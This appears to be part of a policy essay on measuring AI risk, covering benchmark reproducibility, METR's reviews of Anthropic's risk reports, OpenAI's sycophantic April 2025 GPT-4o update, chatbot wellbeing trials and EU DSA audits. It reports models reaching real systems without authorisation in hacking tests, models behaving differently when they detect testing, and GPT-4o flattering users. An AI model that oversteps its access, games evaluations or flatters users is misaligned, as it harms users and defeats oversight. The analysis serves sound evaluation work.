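| Attempts | Number per question and how the score combines them | The same |
| Scoring | Full marking scheme and the version of any AI grader | What counts as success |
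| Safeguards | On or off, and any method used to get round them | The same |
| Uncertainty | Variation between runs | Variation between runs and between questions |

NIST released its guidance on running such tests, AI 800-2, as a draft open for comment until 31 March 2026. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST conceded that consistent practices for validity, transparency and reproducibility "are only beginning to emerge". AI 800-2 is voluntary and, according to ExecutiveGov, covers confidence intervals and how to qualify claims.

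*Best Practice* (2026) builds on that draft and covers nearly everything in the table. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which brings together institutes from the EU and nine countries, including the US and Britain. For tests of AI agents, where tools matter most, it refers readers to NIST's draft and other protocols. It asks evaluators to keep full logs, which is weaker than asking them to publish the logs.

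Some of NAAIMES's advice shows how easily a small detail can change a result. The same model may have materially different abilities at two providers, for example because one compresses it to save money. Answers can vary even at "temperature zero", the setting meant to remove randomness. Evaluators may also adjust their prompts until the model does well, then report its score on the same questions. To prevent this, NAAIMES suggests setting aside 20 to 30% of the questions for the final score.

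The precaution of reserving only some questions for the final score widens that score's margin of error. When a model scores 67% on a 600-question test, the margin is about 3.8 points. If the evaluator keeps only 120 of those questions for the final score, the margin grows to 8.4 points.

The network's members have also run joint exercises in which institutes in several countries test the same models. If the institutes share their questions and settings, agreement between their results is evidence of reproducibility. It is much weaker evidence that a team with new questions would reach the same finding.

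The written description of a test can also be wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during hacking tests. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. A second team following that description would have cut the connection and so could not have reproduced the break-ins. The models also ran without the hacking safeguards in Anthropic's released products, which is normal for such tests. The results are therefore better evidence of what the models can do than of what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

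### Right once or right every time

Most published scores come from a single attempt at each question, or an average over several. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test by researchers at Google, measures whether models succeed every time. It contains 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families of four, and those within a family differ slightly in names, order or layout.

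The researchers ran 18 models six times on each question. From these runs they estimated the chance that a model would get four attempts at one question all right. If *c* of the six attempts were correct, that chance is the number of ways to choose four correct attempts, divided by the number of ways to choose any four:

C(c, 4)/C(6, 4)

One wrong answer out of six leaves the ordinary score for a question at 83% but cuts the consistency score to 5/15, or 33%. Multiplying the consistency scores for all four questions gives the chance of 16 correct answers out of 16.

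| Measure | Five best models |
|---|---|
| Right on a single attempt | 96% to 98% |
| Right at least once in 16 attempts across a family | 100% |
| Right in all 16 attempts | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |

A model with a 97% chance of being right on each of 16 independent attempts would get all 16 right only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The real figure is higher because errors cluster on particular questions. Across the 18 models, Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the lost consistency to questions a model always got wrong and half to questions it sometimes got right.

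Repeating the same question would expose the second kind of failure, but finding the first kind takes new questions. When one of the 12 best models failed any question in a family of four near-identical ones, it usually failed exactly one and answered the other three correctly every time. An evaluator who used only one wording would often have missed the failure.

The results probably exaggerate how often models fail on easy questions in general, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had failed. One person answering alone got only 90.8% of the original questions right. The researchers did not ask the same person the same question repeatedly, so they did not measure how consistently people answer. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the models' wrong answers, and these may have little bearing on chemistry or hacking.

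Outsiders can repeat only part of the test, because Google published 112 of the questions, in 28 families, and held back the rest. If a model passes 86% of families, a team using only the public questions could estimate its consistency to within about 13 percentage points. That is too rough to tell the five best models apart.

### When the lower figure matters to the public

For some harms, the single-attempt score is the right measure. If a clinic's AI system reads 10,000 labels a year and misreads 3% of them, the clinic can expect 300 errors a year, however they are spread.

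The consistency figure matters when one failure in a series is enough to cause harm. Suppose an AI system reads 16 gauges an hour at a chemical plant, and any wrong reading could lead to a leak. People living nearby need all 16 readings to be right. If the system achieves this 86% of the time, about one hour in seven will include an error.

When errors cluster, the risk also falls on the same people, as with the hiring tool that misjudges the same applicants at every employer. If the clinic's system always misreads the label of one medicine, the patients who take it are in danger every time, even though the average error rate is still 3%.

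Safeguards face an even harder test, because an attacker can keep trying. If a model refuses a dangerous request 99% of the time, and each attempt is independent, 100 attempts get through with probability:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

For dangerous abilities, however, the highest figure matters most, and a low consistency score is not reassuring. Someone trying to break into a network can often tell whether an attack has worked, so a model that succeeds once in 16 attempts may be nearly as useful to them as one that succeeds every time.

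A testing standard should therefore specify which figure to report, and for which harm. NAAIMES suggests average accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for risk assessment. Researchers at Princeton went further in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), arguing that accuracy is not enough and that reliability should be a separate aim.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

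Some outside assessments check a company's argument instead of running a test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, did this for the section on misalignment in Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report*. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic based its argument on eight claims, including that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe misalignment unknown to the company was very unlikely.

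Anthropic raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low" and attributed the change to the recent incidents in hacking tests. But it said its arguments probably still supported the older rating, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers call their work relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers say that its feedback did not change their conclusions.

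Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but they gave most of the credit to the models' limited abilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or its efforts to train the models to behave well. A conclusion based on limited abilities can quickly become outdated because the next model may be more capable, while a strong safeguard might continue to work.

The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led them to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have had too much confidence in the monitoring and could not have discovered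 the error.

I think the review is useful, but it is not a replication. The reviewers ran no tests for it and worked from Anthropic's own account of the evidence, so they could find a gap in the reasoning more easily than a mistake in the data.

Reviewers do not always agree with the company. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

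In November METR published work based on much wider access, including extensive non-public data. It agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold for automating AI research.

Readers saw less of the evidence this time because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say where they depended on redacted material, so readers know how much they are taking on trust.

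Even with full disclosure and identical access, another team might have reached a different finding. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it.

### Open questions and secret ones

The best reason to keep test questions secret is that published ones can end up in a model's training data. HCAST, a set of software and research tasks from METR, shows how large the problem can be. About 34% of the tasks have public solutions, as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out. Suppose a model has memorised all of those solutions and can solve half of the remaining tasks:

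0.34 + 0.66 × 0.5 = 67%

The model would look considerably better at new tasks than it is. It is unclear how many of the exposed tasks are in the smaller set METR uses for its best-known graph.

PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that a new NIST programme tests models on data they cannot have seen. Scale also withholds the DualChem questions.

Outsiders cannot find mistakes in a secret test. Kelly and colleagues audited 251 of their own question families, in each of which at least three out of four people had answered the original question correctly. They threw out 115, nearly half, for faults such as ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers or changes that altered the task. They were careful and their questions were easy, so a secret test of advanced chemistry could well contain as many faults, and a model's low score might then reflect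 bad questions.

Safety is a second reason for secrecy. A complete marking scheme for a test on chemical weapons could serve as instructions, and a description of how to evade a company's monitoring could help an attacker or a misaligned model. Commercial secrecy is harder to defend when the withheld facts concern a danger to the public, though Anthropic could argue that helping rivals move faster would itself be dangerous.

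These reasons justify hiding only some things. An evaluator can withhold the questions and still publish the scoring rule, the number of attempts, the state of the safeguards and the uncertainty. It can give everything to a second institute to allow independent reproduction without publication. It can also release old questions once it has replaced them. Neither reason easily excuses the secrecy of the White House framework, because publishing the metrics and any pass mark would not require publishing the test items.

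### Tests that a model can recognise

Some models can detect signs that they are being tested and behave differently. Repeating the test does not solve this, because if a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, ten laboratories can get the same reassuring result and all be wrong about how the model behaves in ordinary use.

Evaluators can search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but NAAIMES warns that finding none does not prove the model was unaware. Anthropic's risk report lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

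The British institute and Anthropic both found Claude Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested, and newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum, they disagreed about whether this was because of better training or because the newer models were more aware of being tested. The test results are the same in either case, but better training would mean less risk to the public, while greater awareness of testing might mean no improvement at all.

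### From a test score to a chance of harm

Even if others can replicate a score, it does not measure the probability of harm. The best DualChem score, 67%, has a margin of error of about 4 points. Converting it into the yearly chance of a chemical attack would require three more estimates. One is the number of attempts, which developers who use capability thresholds cannot measure either.

Suppose experts can narrow each of these only to within a factor of ten:

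| Factor | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts a year | 1 | 10 |
| Chance that the model's help turns failure into success | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Chance that nobody stops the attempt | 1 in 10 | Nearly 1 |
| Expected extra attacks a year | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 10 |

The answer spans a factor of 1,000, which somewhat overstates the uncertainty because three independent estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If each range is a 95% interval on a logarithmic scale, the combined range spans a factor of about 50. This range is still far wider than the uncertainty in the score, and running DualChem again would barely narrow it.

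Interpreting the results is the weakest step in the assessment, and the guidance on testing mostly doesn't cover it. NAAIMES excludes it, along with studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task. GovCIO's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* describes a NIST pilot programme that combines expert judgement with feedback from human testers to examine how systems perform in varied real-world conditions. This could help assess everyday harms, but it is less suited to attacks that nobody has yet carried out.

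The position is worse for the danger that people lose control of AI systems, because this could happen without an attacker and there is no record of past accidents. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. She worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" companies' claims is premature given the state of the science, since companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify.

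An evaluator could still let others challenge this step by publishing each factor, its range and the evidence for it. Another team could then replace a number it disputed and see whether the conclusion changed. If the evaluator publishes only a rating of "low", other teams can't do this, even if the rating is correct.

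## The April 2025 ChatGPT update: harm that pre-release tests missed

The effects of ordinary chatbot conversations should be easier to measure than the chance of a chemical attack, because hundreds of millions of people have them every week and the companies can analyse the logs. Yet in April 2025 OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that had done well in its tests. Within days it found that the model was flattering users and encouraging bad decisions, and it withdrew the update. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong but did not estimate in either how many people the update hurt.

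### How the update reached users

The update changed GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains such updates. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them to please them. In training, the model writes answers to a prompt, and OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, which measure qualities such as whether an answer is correct, safe and popular with users. The model then becomes more likely to produce answers like those that scored well.

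The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked useful alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. Some invented scores show how this can happen. Say a candid answer gets 8 out of 10 on the main signal and 6 for user approval, while a flattering answer gets 6 and 9:

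Main signal has 90% of the weight: candid 7.8, flattering 6.3

Main signal has 50% of the weight: candid 7.0, flattering 7.5

Training favours the candid answer in the first case and the flattering one in the second.

OpenAI used four kinds of check before release:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of questions on maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
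| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users who got the new model | Users seemed to like it |
| Expert testing | Staff who talked to the model and judged its behaviour | Some felt that it was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | No release test tracked sycophancy |

OpenAI released the update because its test results were good, even though a few experts were uneasy about it. It later called this "the wrong call". In the *Chrysler* case, the court ruled that a car safety test must not depend on people's subjective opinions, but in OpenAI's case subjective opinion was the only check that gave any hint of the problem. A standard could respect the ruling and still make use of such opinions by requiring a company to investigate the warning and, if possible, turn it into a measurable test before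 release.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests and to let problems with personality, deception or reliability block a launch even when the A/B results look good. It also planned an optional early-testing phase for some updates and said it would announce even small updates, with their known limitations. It set no figure for how much sycophancy would block a launch.

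### Why single answers and quick ratings mislead

OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. For example, a woman might tell a chatbot every evening about a quarrel with her sister, and each time it might sympathise and say her reaction makes sense. A grader who saw one of these replies would probably mark it as kind and helpful. After three weeks she would have read 21 of them without ever having to think about her sister's side, although no single reply was clearly wrong.

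Even one conversation with a flattering model can affect how people see a conflict. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with either a flattering or a less flattering model. Those who got the flattering model were about 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to make amends. These are stated intentions, and the researchers did not follow up to see who apologised. Across three experiments with 2,405 people, participants also rated the flattering answers as better and trusted the model more, so a company that trains on such ratings rewards the flattery that had these effects.

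First impressions can also be a poor guide to what people will like later. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk to a model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They altered the model's internal activity to increase or reduce "relationship-seeking" behaviour, such as expressing emotions or showing an interest in the user. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Over the four weeks, people also grew sadder about ending their conversations, especially with the relationship-seeking versions. A company that picks models by their first-day ratings may therefore end up with one that people like less over time and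 find harder to leave.

Small tests also miss rare harms. Suppose an update leads 1 in 100,000 users to do something seriously harmful in its first week. In a test on 50,000 people, the chance of seeing no such case is:

e^(−0.5) ≈ 61%

ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so the same rate would have meant 5,000 cases. OpenAI's A/B test recorded what users liked and how much they used the model, so it could easily have missed a case even if one had occurred.

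### People at risk and people harmed

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated the percentage of users who show signs of serious distress in a given week, but not the number. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 800 million. By December 2026, the total had passed 1.2 billion, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*.

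| Sign | Share of weekly users | At 800 million users | At 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |

The last column assumes that the 2025 percentages still hold, but OpenAI warned that they could change materially. Adding up the rows would count some people more than once, because one person can show several signs. Multiplying a weekly figure by 52 would not give a yearly total, because many of the same people may appear in more than one week.

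These very large numbers count people who may be at risk, but they do not show how many of them ChatGPT harmed, helped or left unchanged. To find out, researchers would need to know how often similar people who do not use ChatGPT make suicidal plans. If 0.15% of those non-users also did, the figures would be consistent with ChatGPT having no effect.

People may also turn to a chatbot because they are already distressed. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. OpenAI's method would count such a conversation whether the replies made things better or worse.

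The count also depends on software that classifies conversations, and OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false alarms in order to catch enough of the real cases. Imagine that 1,000 people in a million are really planning suicide, and that the classifier catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else:

Correct flags: 1,000 × 0.80 = 800

False flags: 999,000 × 0.0007 ≈ 700

The classifier would flag 1,500 people, or 0.15%, which matches OpenAI's figure. But nearly half of them would not be planning suicide, and the classifier would miss 200 people who were. OpenAI's announcement gives no error rates, so outsiders cannot correct the estimate.

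### What the trials found

Randomised trials come closer to measuring harm, because chance decides who gets which treatment. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) from MIT and OpenAI assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Some used text and others one of two voices, and the researchers varied the topics. On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the researchers could not rule out other causes of these changes, such as holidays or the time of year.

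People who chatted for longer each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and less sociable at the end of the trial. The analysis controlled for how lonely they were at the start, but not for everything that happened during the month, such as a break-up, which could make someone both lonelier and more inclined to talk to a chatbot. Even the heaviest user averaged only 28 minutes a day, so the trial is weak evidence about people who talk to ChatGPT for hours.

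In a later trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. They also saw more people in person. The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after the trial, but mood and general wellbeing did not change significantly.

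Most of these people used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and some said that without it they had asked friends, family or colleagues for help. This is a plausible explanation, but the result is fragile. The researchers had planned the trial to detect effects about three times as large. Only 74% of the one-day group completed the final survey, compared with 86% of the two-week group. Participants also knew which group they were in.

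Neither trial tested flattery, the fault in the April update. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of flattery with 1,364 Americans. Participants who discussed personal problems with a flattering model rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used a neutral model. They did not spend less time with other people. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried unlabelled flattering, neutral and challenging models, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one.

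In the British trial, Kirk and colleagues found that using a relationship-seeking model for a month had no measurable effect on emotional and social health. But they estimated that for every 23 people who used such a model instead of a colder one, one additional person would come to want it more while liking it less. They regard this pattern as a sign of dependence, though it is not a medical diagnosis and the evidence for it is modest.

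Some studies found benefits. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), students who used an app designed to support wellbeing had more positive feelings than a control group after four and six weeks, and their loneliness fell faster. *CoMPASS* (2026), which introduces a test of whether chatbots encourage dependence, cites two studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did. These results are weak evidence in defense of the April model, because an app built for wellbeing has a different aim from an update tuned partly on user approval. But they are evidence against treating every emotional conversation with a chatbot as harmful.

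Surveys of people who already use companion chatbots give weaker evidence. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, twice and found that sustained companionship with chatbots predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower wellbeing. The study did not randomly assign people to use the service, so other differences between users could explain the result.

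An average can also hide severe harm to a few people. If a chatbot made one user in 1,000 worse by two standard deviations and left the rest alone, the average would move by:

2 × 1/1,000 = 0.002 standard deviations

None of these trials could detect so small a change. Among 1.2 billion users, it would mean 1.2 million people in serious trouble.

### What a standard could require

A standard could begin with long simulated conversations, in which a second AI system plays a user over many sessions and graders judge the whole exchange. This puts no real person at risk. *CoMPASS* does something similar over several turns, with users who are close to total dependence on the chatbot. OpenAI now also tests its models on difficult long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and reports over 95% reliability. It has added emotional reliance to its standard tests for new models.

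A simulated user has no wellbeing to measure, however, so such a test covers only the model's behaviour, not its effect on people. Improvements may also be larger in tests than in real use. In OpenAI's automated tests for emotional reliance, failures fell from 50% to 3%, a cut of 94%, but OpenAI estimated a cut of about 80% in actual conversations. For suicide and self-harm, the cuts were similar, at 61% in tests and an estimated 65% in conversations. Grading is also uncertain, because clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies agreed with each other only 71 to 77% of the time. Chance agreement would be 50% if half the replies were bad.

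Staged release with a comparison group would measure effects on real users. The company would give the update to a random group, keep a similar group on the old model and compare the two for several weeks. Distressed people would be about equally common in both groups, so their tendency to seek out chatbots would no longer distort the result. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% rise in signs of suicidal planning, from 0.15% to 0.165% of users, each group would need about:

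7.84 × (0.0015 + 0.00165)/0.00015² ≈ 1.1 million people

The two groups together would be less than 0.2% of ChatGPT's users. If OpenAI released the update to everyone, the same 10% rise would affect 180,000 more people a week. OpenAI's optional early-testing phase is no substitute, because people who volunteer to try new models may differ from other users, and the plan includes no comparison group.

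Chat logs alone would not be enough, because people may confide more in a warmer model, and signs of suicidal planning could then rise even though nobody was worse off. The company would also need to survey both groups about their lives outside ChatGPT, but the people in the worst state may be the least likely to reply. The comparison would show only whether the new model was worse than the old one. Measuring the effect of chatbots in general requires people who don't use them, and Zhao and colleagues point out that such people are becoming harder to find.

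The ethical objection is that the company would be experimenting on people without their consent, some of them in crisis. A company could reply that an ordinary release exposes everyone to the same danger, and that it would learn less from one. That reply is good when nobody has a particular reason to expect harm, but not when the company's own testers have raised a specific concern about users' safety. The company should then fix the model or test it on consenting adults. Kirk and colleagues' trial, which had ethics approval, informed consent and continuous monitoring, shows that such research is possible.

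A staged release also needs a stopping rule, written in advance, that says which results will halt it. Without one, a company that wants to launch can explain away each bad sign. But frequent checks produce false alarms. If analysts test each day's new data separately for 14 days, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each day, the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 51%

A stricter limit for each check would solve this but delay the detection of real harm. Withdrawing a model can also hurt people. *CoMPASS* cites research on users who grieved when a company replaced the version of a chatbot they were attached to. A stopping rule should therefore allow for a gradual change and support for users when the danger is not urgent.

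Incident reporting would help with harms too rare for any trial to detect. The US frontier laws cover only large single incidents, so a standard could require companies to report each death or psychotic episode that a chatbot may have contributed to. These reports would reveal dangerous replies, but they could not establish a rate of harm, because many users would die by suicide even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. At 10 suicides per 100,000 people a year, close to the world average, that would be about 120,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users.

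Companies will also miss many cases. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who cannot keep up with the disturbing messages. More thorough monitoring would catch more cases, but strangers would read more of people's most private conversations, and some users might stop confiding in anyone. Automatic alerts can fail too. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report of such failures.

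Outside researchers can test a chatbot's replies by using it. Common Sense Media, a child safety group, tested ChatGPT for Teens this way and found that it failed in five key areas, according to *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026). But to study a chatbot's effects on users, researchers need data that the company holds. Fang and colleagues had four OpenAI employees on their team. Zhao and colleagues had to ask participants to share their own usage records, and only 326 shared them for the follow-up.

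Full access to the logs would be hard to justify, because a conversation about someone's marriage or illness can identify them even without a name. A standard could instead let approved researchers submit analyses to run on the company's secure computers and receive only totals, with users' separate consent required before anyone reads transcripts. Companies may object that this exposes commercial secrets and costs money. Neither objection is strong against publishing the error rates of the classifier behind the 0.15% figure, and those rates would reveal nothing about any user.

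## The EU Digital Services Act: yearly assessments of risks to society

Since 2023 the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has required the largest online services to assess every year how their design may harm society. This includes their recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts, videos or products each user sees. The requirement is probably the longest-running legal duty of its kind for AI systems in everyday use. The companies have published several rounds of reports, which contain many risk scores but few measurements of harm.

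### What Article 34 requires

The duty applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, a threshold set out in the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026). Article 34 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022) tells them to assess the "systemic risks" that arise from their design, functioning or use. The AI Act uses that term for dangers from the most capable models, but in the DSA it covers four kinds of harm:

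- the spread of illegal content, such as terrorist propaganda or child sexual abuse material
- harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy and free expression
- harm to civic debate, elections and public security
- harm to public health, to minors and to people's physical and mental wellbeing, including gender-based violence

A company must consider the severity and probability of each risk at least once a year, and before it launches any function likely to have a critical impact on these risks. Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to reduce them.

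Neither article sets a limit on how much risk is acceptable. The company describes the risks and its response to them, and the European Commission decides afterwards whether the response was good enough. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. The law firm Slaughter and May says the scheme relies on "self-incrimination", since a company has to explain how its own product harms people.

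The law adds two outside checks. An independent auditor hired by the company reviews its compliance every year. Researchers can also get data under Article 40, as Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. Researchers vetted by regulators may request a company's internal data to study systemic risks or to test whether its safeguards work. Others, including researchers at non-profits, have a right to any data that is publicly accessible on the service.

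### Terrorist content in X's 2025 report

The social network X, formerly Twitter, has more than 94 million monthly users in the EU. In its third yearly report, X (2025) first scores how large each risk would be without any safeguards (the "inherent" risk), based on probability and severity. It then scores the strength of its controls and multiplies the two scores to get the residual risk.

The report's treatment of terrorist content shows what evidence lies behind the scores:

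| Step | X's rating | Evidence given |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Likely | Numbers of suspended accounts and removed posts, blanked out |
| Scope of harm | Very high | An argument that attacks and their glorification cause fear and panic |
| Scale of harm | High | Share of user reports, blanked out |
| Chance of remedy | Rarely remediable | An argument that victims seldom recover their former state |
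| Inherent risk | Critical | The ratings above |
| Controls | "Defined" | A list of nine measures, with no figures for their effect |

The blanked-out numbers prevent anyone outside from checking the ratings. But the method would be weak even if X published them, because it estimates probability from the number of times X took action. Suppose users post 10,000 pieces of terrorist content in one year and X finds 80% of them. The next year they post 15,000 and X, with fewer moderators, finds 40%:

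Year one: 8,000 removed, 2,000 left up

Year two: 6,000 removed, 9,000 left up

More than four times as much terrorist content stays online, but the danger seems to have shrunk because removals fall by a quarter. The number of removals is also a poor measure of inherent risk, because it depends on X's controls and inherent risk is supposed to exclude them.

A random sample would avoid this problem. If reviewers checked 100,000 randomly chosen views of posts by EU users and found terrorist content in 20, the true rate would probably lie between 12 and 31 per 100,000. Another team could draw its own sample and compare the results.

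The figures that X does give support few conclusions. In six months it received over 335,000 reports of illegal content and found over 120,000 of them justified. It then received 1,952 appeals and reversed 363 decisions. X says this means only 0.18% of its decisions were overturned, "indicating a high level of accuracy". With the denominator that X uses for its appeal rate, the share is about 0.3%. The larger problem is that most people never appeal, so the share is a poor measure of how many decisions were wrong. X reversed 19% of the decisions that people did appeal.

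### What auditors refused to endorse

In the first audits, published in 2024, most auditors avoided judging whether a company had assessed its risks well. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all 19 audits and found that auditors mainly checked procedure, such as whether a company had documented its process and linked each risk to a safeguard. The law gave them no benchmark for a good assessment. Most of their opinions on Articles 34 and 35 were positive.

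The auditors of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok gave no opinion on these duties. An industry group to which most of the auditors belong had advised members to withhold opinions where the Commission was already investigating, because it might have evidence they had not seen. That concern is reasonable, but following the advice means that auditors scrutinize companies under suspicion the least.

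Only X received negative opinions on its risk management. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, found that X had not properly analysed how its recommender system, moderation, advertising and use of data affected the risks. X also had a policy of leaving more borderline posts online while showing them to fewer people. It counted this policy only as a safeguard, but FTI thought it could equally be a source of risk. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations, citing the Commission's investigation, and hired another auditor, BDO. The following year, BDO gave no opinion on the duties under investigation.

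Such changes can distort the overall statistics. KPMG (2026), itself an auditor, reports that negative opinions fell from 11% to 6% between the first and second years, while positive ones rose from 72% to 79%. These percentages and those for "positive with comments" add up to 100% in both years, so they appear to leave out withheld opinions. If so, an auditor that withholds an opinion where its predecessor gave a negative one would improve the figures even if safety stayed the same. The results also depend on whether one counts individual opinions or overall verdicts. According to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, 19 platforms still had a negative overall verdict in the second year, because failing a single duty is enough for one.

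Auditors can be firmer when they have something definite to judge. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that Pornhub again refused to check every visitor's age, arguing that checks would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. FTI, which also audits Pornhub, rejected this argument and found the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

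### Figures the companies have but do not publish

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) reviewed three years of reports from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X. It found vague descriptions of risk, irrelevant or missing data, and unsupported claims about safeguards (EDRi, *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments*, 2026). For example, ECNL (2026) notes that TikTok rated its remaining risk to fundamental rights as "Medium" but gave no substantive information about how it reached that rating.

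Meta and TikTok do have relevant data, at least on the risks to minors. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) compares their EU reports with internal documents that have come out in American lawsuits. Both companies list tools such as break reminders, screen-time limits and parental controls among their safeguards, but the internal data show that often fewer than 2% of minors used them. If 2% of teenagers use a tool and it halves their late-night use, late-night use among all teenagers falls by only about 1%.

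The companies had reason to expect this. Meta had correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use an optional break reminder. TikTok's leadership at first required that new screen-time tools reduce use of the app by no more than 5%. Many of these documents concern American users and come from filings by people suing the companies, who naturally pick the most damaging ones. Still, a prediction of 99% non-use is hard to explain away by context, and a regulator assessing the safeguard would need to know about it.

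The 2026 reports cover generative AI in more detail, but the same weakness remains. TikTok reports labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year. Scott and Jahangir point out that it is unclear whether this was all the synthetic content on the platform, so readers cannot tell whether TikTok labelled nearly all of it or a small part.

### Why effects on society are hard to measure

Better data from the companies would settle how often people see harmful posts or use a safety tool, but not how a recommender system affects a country's elections or its teenagers' mental health.

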